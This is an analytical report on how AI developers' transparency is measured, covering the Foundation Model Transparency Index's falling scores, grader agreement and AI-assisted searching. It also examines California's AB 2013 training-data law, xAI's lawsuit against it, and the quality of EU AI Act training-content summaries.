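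The gap between the highest and lowest of the nine scores also grew, from 34 points in 2024 to 77 in 2025. The gap between IBM and Meta grew from 4 points to 64. A buyer choosing between them on openness would have learned almost nothing from the 2024 totals.

### The difference made by who wrote the report

All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, and seven did so again in 2025. The Index team wrote the other two, for Anthropic and Mistral, from public sources, so those reports initially contained only what the companies had already published.

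| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14, then 13) | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Almost all of the fall disappears when the comparison uses the same companies and the same way of gathering information. This does not show that the method explains the rest, because Anthropic and Mistral had such different results. Anthropic discussed its scores at length with the team and lost only 5 points. Mistral lost 37, partly because the team scored Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, in 2024 and Mistral Medium 3, whose weights the company does not release, in 2025.

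Among the 13 companies, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company can use its own report to publish facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff. On 59% of the upstream indicators, which cover data and computing, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

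One test of the second explanation uses six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as the model's weights or a change log. The Index team should find these whether or not the company helps. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. If the groups differed only in method, the two averages should be about the same. But the gap is smaller than in the total scores, so the method probably matters too.

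### Stricter rules or less information?

A company can lose a point because the criteria became stricter or because it disclosed less, and both seem to have happened to OpenAI. It failed the new capabilities indicator with an answer about coding, math, science and visual perception. That answer was at least as informative as the one about "more useful responses" that had passed for GPT-4, so OpenAI probably lost the point because of the stricter rule. OpenAI had also named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name anyone in 2025. A bare company name is still enough to meet that indicator, so stricter criteria don't explain the loss of that point.

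The total score doesn't distinguish between the two losses. To separate them, someone would have to grade the 2025 answers under the 2024 rules, or the 2024 answers under the 2025 rules. Wan and colleagues report doing neither. The new scorecard is also easier in some respects, since developers need to disclose only their five largest data sources and get credit for naming whoever holds a missing figure.

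Nine indicators stayed exactly the same in all three editions. Wan and colleagues consider comparing the same companies on these nine the most controlled comparison available, but they give only examples of changed answers, without totals. Even a full count would cover only 81 of the nine companies' 900 scores each year.

Anthropic, Amazon and Google received 174 zeros between them. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement that the information is proprietary. Amazon acknowledged on 33 indicators that it doesn't disclose the information publicly, and Google did so on 30. If none of these 90 answers earned a point, refusals to disclose account for just over half of the zeros, and more lenient grading of the same answers would not have changed those zeros.

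OpenAI's report, published by Stanford CRFM, discloses even less about data and computing. The first 29 entries cover these subjects, and OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to 24 of them. It earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. The other four answers were too vague to pass. One describes the training data as "diverse datasets", and another mentions "rigorous filtering" without listing the steps. Returning to more lenient rules could therefore have given OpenAI at most four more points for these answers.

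Some companies may have left entries blank because a general sentence that once passed would fail under the stricter criteria. The scores don't show how often this happened. But a reader who sees "Not disclosed" instead of "diverse datasets" loses very little, and at least knows that the company hasn't provided the information.

### Information that companies stopped publishing

The facts that companies disclosed in 2024 are still public, but several companies didn't disclose the equivalent facts about their newer models.

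AI21 Labs reported training its 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no such figure for Jamba 1.6. The criterion for data size is nearly the same in Stanford CRFM's 2024 and 2025 records, so a similar answer would almost certainly have earned the point. AI21 also stopped reporting the energy it used in training, which it had put at 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours.

In 2024 Amazon explained how it numbered the versions of its Titan models, and promised to tell customers about new versions and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it doesn't publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models, though its Bedrock service labels each model with a stage in its life cycle. Customers could use the earlier information directly. For example, a help desk that has tested one version thoroughly needs to know how much notice it will get before that version is withdrawn.

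OpenAI disclosed less about how it enforces its usage policies for o3 than it had for GPT-4. The GPT-4 system card said that staff and automated systems look for misuse, and that users who repeatedly break the rules can be warned, suspended or banned. For o3, Wan and colleagues found only a much less detailed passage, about the model refusing to use its image tool when a request may violate the policies.

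Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Several of its answers in 2024 had come from its Llama 2 report, including the one on which kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice. Meta also stopped disclosing the stages of training, the objective of each stage and the instructions it gave to people who created data. Its score fell in all three parts of the Index, by 8 points upstream, 13 on the model and 8 downstream.

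One change in Meta's disclosures matters less than it seems. In 2024, Meta reported that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025, it reported 7.38 million hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips but not the number of chips, which the rule requires. Researchers can still estimate the total computing power from the chip type and hours. The number of chips would mainly help them estimate how long the training took.

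Wan and colleagues connect these changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market, and cite copyright lawsuits and competition as reasons for secrecy about data and computing. That is plausible, but the same pressures apply to IBM and Writer, which disclosed more. The team also selected the examples and gave no count of how many answers got worse. The examples show that some companies withdrew information, but not how much of the 6-point fall this explains.

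### What IBM and Writer disclosed

IBM scored 95, ten points above the previous record, which a developer set under the more lenient rules. IBM gained 12 points upstream, 6 on the model and 13 downstream, and it earned six points that no other company did.

Some of its answers are specific enough to be useful to a buyer. According to Stanford CRFM's record of IBM's report, the training text is 80% English, 2.1% Spanish and 6.9% unknown, with ten other languages at no more than 2.3% each. The record also explains how IBM identified the languages. The Spanish help desk couldn't tell from AI21's "80% English, 20% Unknown" how much of the training text was Spanish. IBM's figure doesn't measure how well the model answers in Spanish, but it shows that Spanish is a small enough part of the data that the help desk should test the model carefully.

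Outsiders can also check some of IBM's arithmetic. It estimates that training its Granite 3.0 8B model took 5.66 × 10²³ operations, and it gives the chip-hours and the operations per chip-hour behind the estimate:

832,102 × 6.8 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 5.66 × 10²³

This confirms that the answer is consistent, but not that IBM recorded the hours correctly. IBM puts the total for the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, at 5.30 × 10²⁴, more than nine times as much. Counting only the final run of the one model would leave out most of the computing used to develop the family.

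IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose what their models cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, and Writer put its cost at $7–8 million, mostly for computing. Wan and colleagues stress that such costs are very hard for outsiders to estimate. Still, two fairly small costs from companies that sell to businesses are a poor guide to what the largest models cost.

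IBM earned some of its points without revealing much. It got three for having acquired no human-made data and two for stating that it doesn't train on customers' prompts. The two answers about prompts are short, but a bank that plans to send confidential documents to the model would want to know what they say.

IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* attributes the result to making transparency a guiding principle from the start. That may be true, but IBM presumably had the same principle in 2024, when it scored 64, so it must have done something differently in 2025. It may have put more work into the form, using the new example answers as a guide.

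Writer's rise from 56 to 72 came mostly from the downstream part, where it gained 11 points. The two companies' results show that a developer can score well under the stricter rules, at least if it sells mainly to businesses. But most companies facing the same rules scored lower, so these results don't establish that the rules caused the extra disclosure.

### A longer view, and the next edition

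Six companies have been in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score rose from about 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025. The 2025 average was still higher than the 2023 average, although many of the criteria had become harder to meet. But this comparison overstates the companies' improvement, because the Index team gathered all the answers in 2023, while five of the six companies supplied their own in 2025.

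The gain since 2023 also comes mainly from two companies. AI21 Labs rose by 41 points and Amazon by 27, both from very low scores, while the other four lost a combined 25 points. Meta and OpenAI went from the two highest scores of the six in 2023 to the two lowest in 2025. Both had earned points in the first edition for general descriptions or for the kind of research papers they now publish less often.

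As of 29 July 2026, the Index's website had no 2026 edition, and the results page from Bommasani and colleagues still listed the December 2025 scores as the latest. In a paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise in a 2026 edition because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data. If the team keeps the 2025 indicators, it will be able for the first time to compare a company's answers under the stricter rules from one year to the next.

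## Can graders judge whether an answer is specific, complete and true?

A score such as IBM's 95 is only as reliable as the grading behind it. Someone has to find what the developer disclosed, decide whether it meets the pass rule and, ideally, check whether it is true. AI agents can now help with the search. Trained graders mostly agree on what passes, but they can seldom tell whether a company's answer is true.

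### Finding the disclosure

For the six companies that didn't submit reports in 2025, the Index team compared its own search with an AI agent's. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, received each indicator's definition, pass rule and example answer. It could run up to ten web searches per indicator, only on the company's own sites, and read any PDFs it found. Team members then marked which search had found more.

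Overall, the agent found more than people did on 13 indicators per company and less on 8, but the results varied by subject, as these averages from Wan and colleagues show:

| Part of the Index | Indicators where people found more | Indicators where the agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (data, labour, computing) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream (use and policies) | 2.7 | 8.7 |

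Their explanation is that facts about data and computing tend to be in a few long documents that need careful reading, while a company's policies are spread over many web pages, and people are more likely to overlook one. The 2023 edition relied on human searches alone, so it probably missed some information too, although finding it would not always have changed a score.

The agent also returned false positives, passages that looked relevant but didn't answer the question. For example, an agent looking for the abilities a developer trained for might return an announcement that the model is excellent at coding. People mostly erred by overlooking relevant passages, which can deprive a developer of a point it deserves. False positives can give developers points for uninformative statements, a problem the team had just rewritten its rules to remove.

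The agent proposed a score for every indicator, but the team used none of these scores. Wan and colleagues say that judging whether a passage was relevant often took deep knowledge of the field. They don't say how many false positives there were, so we can't tell from the test how often the agent was right. Agents built on newer models may do better.

In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) gave a language model more of the grading. They examined what developers disclosed about 26 models that can write code, on 20 topics such as consent, licensing, pay and energy use. For each document and topic, the language model answered five yes-or-no questions and had to quote a passage for every yes. Automatic checks then rejected some quotations that clearly didn't support the answer. People who scored a sample gave exactly the same score as each other 79% of the time, and the language model matched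 them 69% of the time.

Scores depended heavily on which documents the audit covered. Models averaged 1.77 out of 5 when it covered only their model cards, and 2.82 when it also covered the documents that the cards referred to. When Xu and colleagues compared newer releases with older ones, they found 14 large declines in disclosure and 7 large improvements using the cards alone, but 7 large declines and 16 large improvements using the other documents as well. They also found documents that described a different version from the one being graded. Similarly, IBM's report on Granite 3.3 gave risk scores for Granite 3.0.

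Automated grading can be very cheap. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used several language models to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. It put xAI and Anthropic at about 80%, but they scored 14 and 46 in the 2025 Index. The two scorecards cover different questions, and the Atlas puts 45% of its weight on safety evaluations and critical risks, so the gap doesn't prove either is wrong. But buyers who saw only one scorecard could form opposite impressions of xAI, depending on which one they saw.

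### Deciding whether an answer passes

The Index's two graders agreed on 85.2% of scores in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025 before they discussed them. In 2025, they initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores.

These percentages look better than they are, because graders can agree by luck. Suppose two graders ignore the answers and each give a zero to a random 90% of them. They will still agree 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

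*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be estimated for 2025 from published figures. The companies' responses raised the average score by 9.71 points to 40.69, so the graders had first passed about 31% of answers. Two graders who each passed a random 31% would agree on about 57% of answers (0.31² + 0.69²). The observed agreement was 89.4%, so kappa is about (0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.75, compared with the 0.67 that the team reported for 2023. For 2024, any initial pass rate between 40% and 60% gives about 0.70. Agreement therefore still improved in 2025 after correcting for chance.

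Clearer rules are a plausible cause of the rise in agreement. The rules stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, and agreement barely changed even though the graders had more practice and companies had started to write their own answers. It rose only when the team rewrote the rules. But the example answers introduced that year and the change of companies could have raised agreement even under the old rules. A better test would have graders score the same answers under the old and new rules.

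The average also doesn't show how well graders do on difficult answers, because it includes answers like "Not disclosed", which take little judgement to score as zero. If half of the 1,300 answers in 2025 were that obvious, all 138 disagreements would be among the other 650, and the graders would have agreed on only 79% of those.

Two graders can also agree on whether an answer is useful and both be wrong. If a rule accepts any clear description, both may pass an answer as vague as "more useful responses". The graders here belong to the team that wrote the rules, so a regulator's staff working from the same text might agree less often.

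Still, yes-or-no rules seem to produce more consistent grades than general ratings of quality. In tests for *MetaGAI* (2026), two doctoral students rated 100 model cards and dataset descriptions from 1 to 5, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.44. In similar tests for *AdaQE-CG* (2026), correlations ranged from about 0.20 to 0.51 between groups of master's students and from 0.12 to 0.33 for language models. The Index's kappa of 0.75 can be roughly compared with these figures, because kappa equals the correlation between two graders' scores when both pass the same share of answers. Some of the difference may be because many of the Index's answers were blank, which made them easier to grade.

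Graders can judge completeness only against what the rule requires. If the rule requires five data sources and a developer names five, the answer looks complete even if the developer left out its largest source.

### Checking whether an answer is true

A developer can earn a point in the Index with a specific and complete answer that is false. Wan and colleagues accept only what companies themselves publish or report. They exclude news coverage because it might bias the results and the company may not have confirmed it. This rule treats companies evenly, but it also prevents graders from using a journalist's evidence that a company's answer is wrong.

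Who could check an answer depends on what it is about. The statements in this table are invented.

| Statement | Who could check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| "The model has 8 billion parameters" | Anyone, if the weights are public | Count them |
| "The model scored 80% on this test" | Anyone with the code, the prompts and access to the model | Run the test again |
| "Training used 500 megawatt-hours" | The data centre's owner, or an auditor | Compare the figure with meter readings |
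| "These are our five largest data sources" | An auditor who can see the training data | Measure the files |
| "We trained the model for Spanish" | An auditor who can see the training records | Look for Spanish examples and targets |

Graders can check the first two statements using published artefacts, such as weights and test code. But only five of the 13 developers in 2025 had released their flagship model's weights, and only two had published the code and prompts for their capability tests. Only someone with access to the company's or its supplier's records can check the other three statements.

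An auditor could learn a lot from a sample. Suppose 5 of a developer's 100 answers are false and an auditor checks 10 at random. The chance of missing all five is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58,

so the auditor has a 42% chance of catching at least one. Checking 30 answers raises that to 84%. If the developer doesn't know which answers the auditor will choose, it has a reason to be careful with all of them, provided that a false answer costs it something, such as a fine or a lost contract.

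The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies, found that almost none of the companies gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also pay outside testers, which gives even honest testers a reason to be lenient if they hope for more work.

### The White House commitments

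Graders face the same problem when they score promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about AI safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

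Many of the promises were vague. For example, companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "advancing privacy" without saying what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues had to develop more specific criteria as they scored, partly because scorers disagreed. A different team could reasonably have chosen stricter or looser criteria.

A zero in this study means that the team found too little public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some of them may have had good protection but not disclosed it, since the commitment didn't require them to publish anything and they may have feared helping thieves. A one doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either, because the team used only the companies' own disclosures. A company that exaggerated its precautions could score higher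 than one that took better precautions and kept them private.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report on each commitment, for example six months after making it. Companies would then know before they signed what they would have to show, and graders would have less to interpret. Someone would still have to check that the reports were true.

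### Expert grades instead of pass rules

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies by expert judgement instead of pass rules. For the summer 2026 edition of its assessment, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside reviewers read the evidence and gave letter grades for whole domains, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33 (an F).

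Reviewers can mark down an empty answer even if it is true and relevant. Four of the companies had published no safety framework. They received only a little credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". If a yes-or-no indicator measured only whether a company had signed, signing would earn the full point.

Reviewers can also compare a company's policy with its conduct. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written but lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company. An indicator based only on whether a policy exists would not reflect this conduct.

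The drawback of having no fixed weights is that a company can't easily predict its grade. The institute gives each company recommendations, but nobody can say how much following one would raise its grade. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. Even the letter grades can be uncertain, as OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the report's table and a C+ in its text.

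Small differences between companies' scores can depend on one reviewer. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, and one raised a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by 1/(7 × 6), or about 0.02. That is more than the gap between Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). The effect is larger in practice because not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely its reviewers agreed, although they can for the Transparency Index.

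Expert reviewers can't always tell whether a company's answer is true either. They can use news reports and outside tests, but the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

The two methods produce fairly similar rankings. Eight companies appear in both the 2025 Transparency Index and the 2026 Safety Index, and the correlation between their ranks is 0.79. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places in both. DeepSeek's ranks differ most, at fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. It disclosed more about its computing than most developers but had no published safety framework, so the gap may come from what each index measures rather than the grading method. Isolating the effect of the method would require giving the same answers to graders with pass rules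 and to experts without them.

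## Do disclosure laws require specifics or accept general summaries?

Developers can decline to take part in a transparency index, as most of those invited in 2025 did, but they can't lawfully ignore a disclosure statute. They can still answer vaguely if the statute's wording allows it. California and the European Union both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. California's law lists the subjects to cover and leaves the level of detail to the developer, while the European Commission provides a form with size bands, thresholds and instructions. Developers have given more names and numbers on the Commission's form than under California's law, but they have left some of the form's most useful fields almost empty.

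### California's twelve headings

California's training data law, AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111), requires developers to post documentation on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of their datasets under twelve headings. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to any developer that offers Californians a generative AI system released in 2022 or later, with exceptions for some security, aviation and military systems.

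Six of the headings start with "whether". They cover whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data, cleaned it, or used synthetic data. The other six cover the datasets' sources or owners, their purpose, their size, the types of data in them, when the developer collected them and when it first used them. The developer can give the size as a general range.

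The law defines "train" to include testing and fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, but it doesn't define "high-level". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that this leaves unclear what developers must disclose, and that the law has no compliance mechanism. A developer could reasonably read "high-level summary" as a list of 50 named datasets or as a few paragraphs that name none.

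OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's public systems in a few paragraphs, totaling fewer than 300 words. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, followed the statute's headings one by one in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), but its answers are just as general.

| Required item | OpenAI | Inflection AI |
|---|---|---|
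| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data | Public, licensed and proprietary datasets, some of them commissioned and some synthetic |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose | They help its systems "better understand human language and the world" | They further its mission to unite emotional and "raw" intelligence |

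A novelist could not tell from these answers whether either company used her book. Both answers would have failed even the Index's old rule on data sources.

OpenAI answers the copyright question by writing that its data "may be protected by copyright". Any developer that trains on web pages almost certainly uses copyrighted text, so a novelist would learn very little from a plain "yes" and even less from "may". OpenAI also writes that it first used its datasets in 2021 and is still collecting data, so the date can be right only for its earliest datasets. A researcher can't use that date to find out when any particular dataset went into a model.

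The statute requires developers to report the number of "data points" but doesn't define the term. OpenAI gives the size of its training data as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content. If web pages average 1,000 tokens, a developer with 10 trillion tokens of web text could truthfully report 10 billion pages instead. A reader comparing two companies that had the same amount of data but used different units might think that one had a thousand times as much as the other.

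The statement does have one practical use, which is to tell users that OpenAI trains on information from them and how to opt out. The law's main sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, had a broader aim. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* reports that she wanted to help consumers judge whether they have confidence in a system. The statement can't help them choose between OpenAI's systems because the same text covers all of them.

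Anthropic's filing was similar. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both companies' disclosures as broad descriptions that lack details about particular datasets. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, observes that many developers seemed to be waiting for the large ones to publish and would probably model their own statements on them. If so, the first companies to file have largely settled what "high-level" means in practice, and they had an incentive to choose an undemanding standard.

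### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general in late 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013. In January 2026 it asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports two main arguments: that the law forces xAI to give up valuable information without compensation, and that it is unconstitutionally vague. xAI also claims a violation of its right to free speech.

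To support the first argument, xAI says that if OpenAI discovered xAI was training on an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. On vagueness, xAI objects that the law doesn't define "high-level", "datasets" or "data point", according to the online wiki article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*.

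The two arguments are in tension. OpenAI could learn of xAI's dataset only if the law required xAI to identify it, and a law that clearly required this would be less vague. If a few general paragraphs are enough, xAI can comply without revealing the dataset. The Institute for Law & AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures and didn't sue. xAI can fairly reply that it doesn't know which reading a court would adopt. If it publishes only a general summary, a court may later find that it should have named its datasets, but once it names them, it can't make that information secret again.

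Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 5 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI had to show that the law would make it disclose actual trade secrets to win on compensation, and that the court found its claim too abstract. xAI therefore lost this round partly because it had described its data too generally.

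Section 3111 states no fine, but AB 2013 still has practical force. California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against xAI, and in the same ruling the court treated that as a credible enough threat for the case to go ahead.

Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. He didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Outside groups had until 22 July 2026 to file briefs, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a digital policy group's guide to the case, expected an opinion later in the year.

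### The European template

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. On its own, that phrase is no more exact than "high-level". But the Act also requires providers to follow a template, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives instructions for each field. These are the main ones:

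| Subject | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
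| Crawled websites | The crawler's name and behaviour, the period of collection, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models on the market that generated it, and information about any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images, that the provider used, so at most 33 datasets of each type can count as large. The Commission forbids providers from splitting a dataset to keep its parts under the threshold.

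The threshold is clear, but a summary that meets it may not tell a novelist whether a developer used their book. BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books, contains about a billion words. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset would need more than 300 billion tokens to count as large. The developer could therefore train on all of BookCorpus and mention only "literary texts" in its general description.

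The size bands are even looser. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom, and the highest band has no upper limit. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing ranges like these over precise figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all ticked the highest band for text, so the answer doesn't distinguish them. Kieran Maynard, who collects these summaries, makes the same point in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, but finds that the questions about sources reveal differences between providers.

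The field on crawled websites has the most potential. A provider that used content from two million domains would have to list 200,000 of them, which it could do in a downloadable file. A newspaper could search the file for its own address and decide whether to object. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The Commission's wording is inconsistent. The field's instructions call for a list of names such as "example.com", but its title is "Summary of the most relevant domain names crawled", and the accompanying notice describes the requirement as a summary of the list "in a summarised narrative form". A company that would rather not name any websites can cite the word "narrative" to justify leaving them out. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the requirement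 soon after the template came out.

For websites below the cut-off, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

### Five summaries and one failure

The duty to publish has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking it until 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) looks at what companies did in the meantime.

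They split the template into 242 small checks. For example, the field for the provider's name and contact details became two checks, one for each. Each check scores 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 otherwise, and important questions have a higher weight. The checks produce two percentages. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can access and understand it. Questions that don't apply to a model don't affect its score.

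By 20 January 2026, the researchers had found four summaries, plus a Microsoft file that resembled the template but had only the title "Data Summary".

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
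| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft's file shows that a document can be well structured and still disclose very little. It scored 87% for transparency on checks of the whole document, such as its structure and format, but 4% on public datasets and 0% on crawled data. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft gave a general statement that didn't answer the question, writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

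A high grade doesn't always mean that readers learn much. Bria AI reported that it trains only on licensed data. The template requires very little about licensed data, so most of the checks didn't apply and Bria scored well with a short document. The grades are also stricter than the law in one respect, because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory. Unlike the Index's graders, their evaluators didn't work independently. One scored each summary, and the second went through the scores with the first, so it isn't surprising that they recorded no disagreements.

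In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still reported no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Some large companies had published a few lines about training data in their model cards, but Open Future, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, considered these well short of even the diluted template.

### After the Commission could impose fines

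The large developers published their summaries shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July, although it covers Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had put on the EU market the previous November. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The law and the template were the same in January as in July, so the prospect of fines is the most likely reason for the timing. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

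The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of the three researchers work, has continued to count the summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 on 7 August. By 2 December, the lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that lacked a summary the lab thought they needed. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary the lab could find. The lab has since found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

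In late August the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, also sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the office.

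Quality has improved much less than quantity. Only ten of the 64 summaries the lab had graded by December got B+ or better for both transparency and usefulness. All ten came from smaller companies and public or open projects, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. No summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI got better than C+ for transparency or C for usefulness.

The table compares Google's summary with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 to show where each stops giving specifics.

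| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on platforms such as GitHub | Data from the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" |
| Name of the crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A link to a list of its crawlers |
| Most relevant domain names | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" | Kinds of site, and "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net" | Public websites in the same four sectors |
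| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed others | Types of model, such as "large language models" | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly others |

The crawler names are useful because a website owner who reads "GPTBot" can add a line to the site's settings that tells this crawler to stay away. Naming Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is less informative than it seems because the archive has dated versions with different contents. The lab complains that most providers don't identify the version, so nobody can look up which pages a model might have learned from.

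Anthropic's answer on domain names is as vague as "text generation". It lists .com, .org and .net, which so many websites use that the answer excludes almost nothing. The lab found in August that no provider had named the websites it crawls. Its report on Anthropic's summary, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the section on crawled data 65% for transparency, because Anthropic describes its crawler properly, but only 24% for usefulness.

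Even tick-boxes don't guarantee comparable answers. The template has two boxes, "Yes" and "No", for whether the provider has commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. Anthropic ticked "Yes". OpenAI added a third box, "Other (see below)", ticked it, and wrote that its partnerships may include access to archives, among other things. Another question is whether the provider trained on users' interactions with "the AI model". Anthropic answered yes. OpenAI answered no, probably because it took the question to be about GPT-6 Astra alone, which had no users before its release. But OpenAI answered yes to the next question, about users of its other products and services, and explained that it may train on what people do in ChatGPT. A reader who compared only the answers about "the AI model" could wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on its users' conversations.

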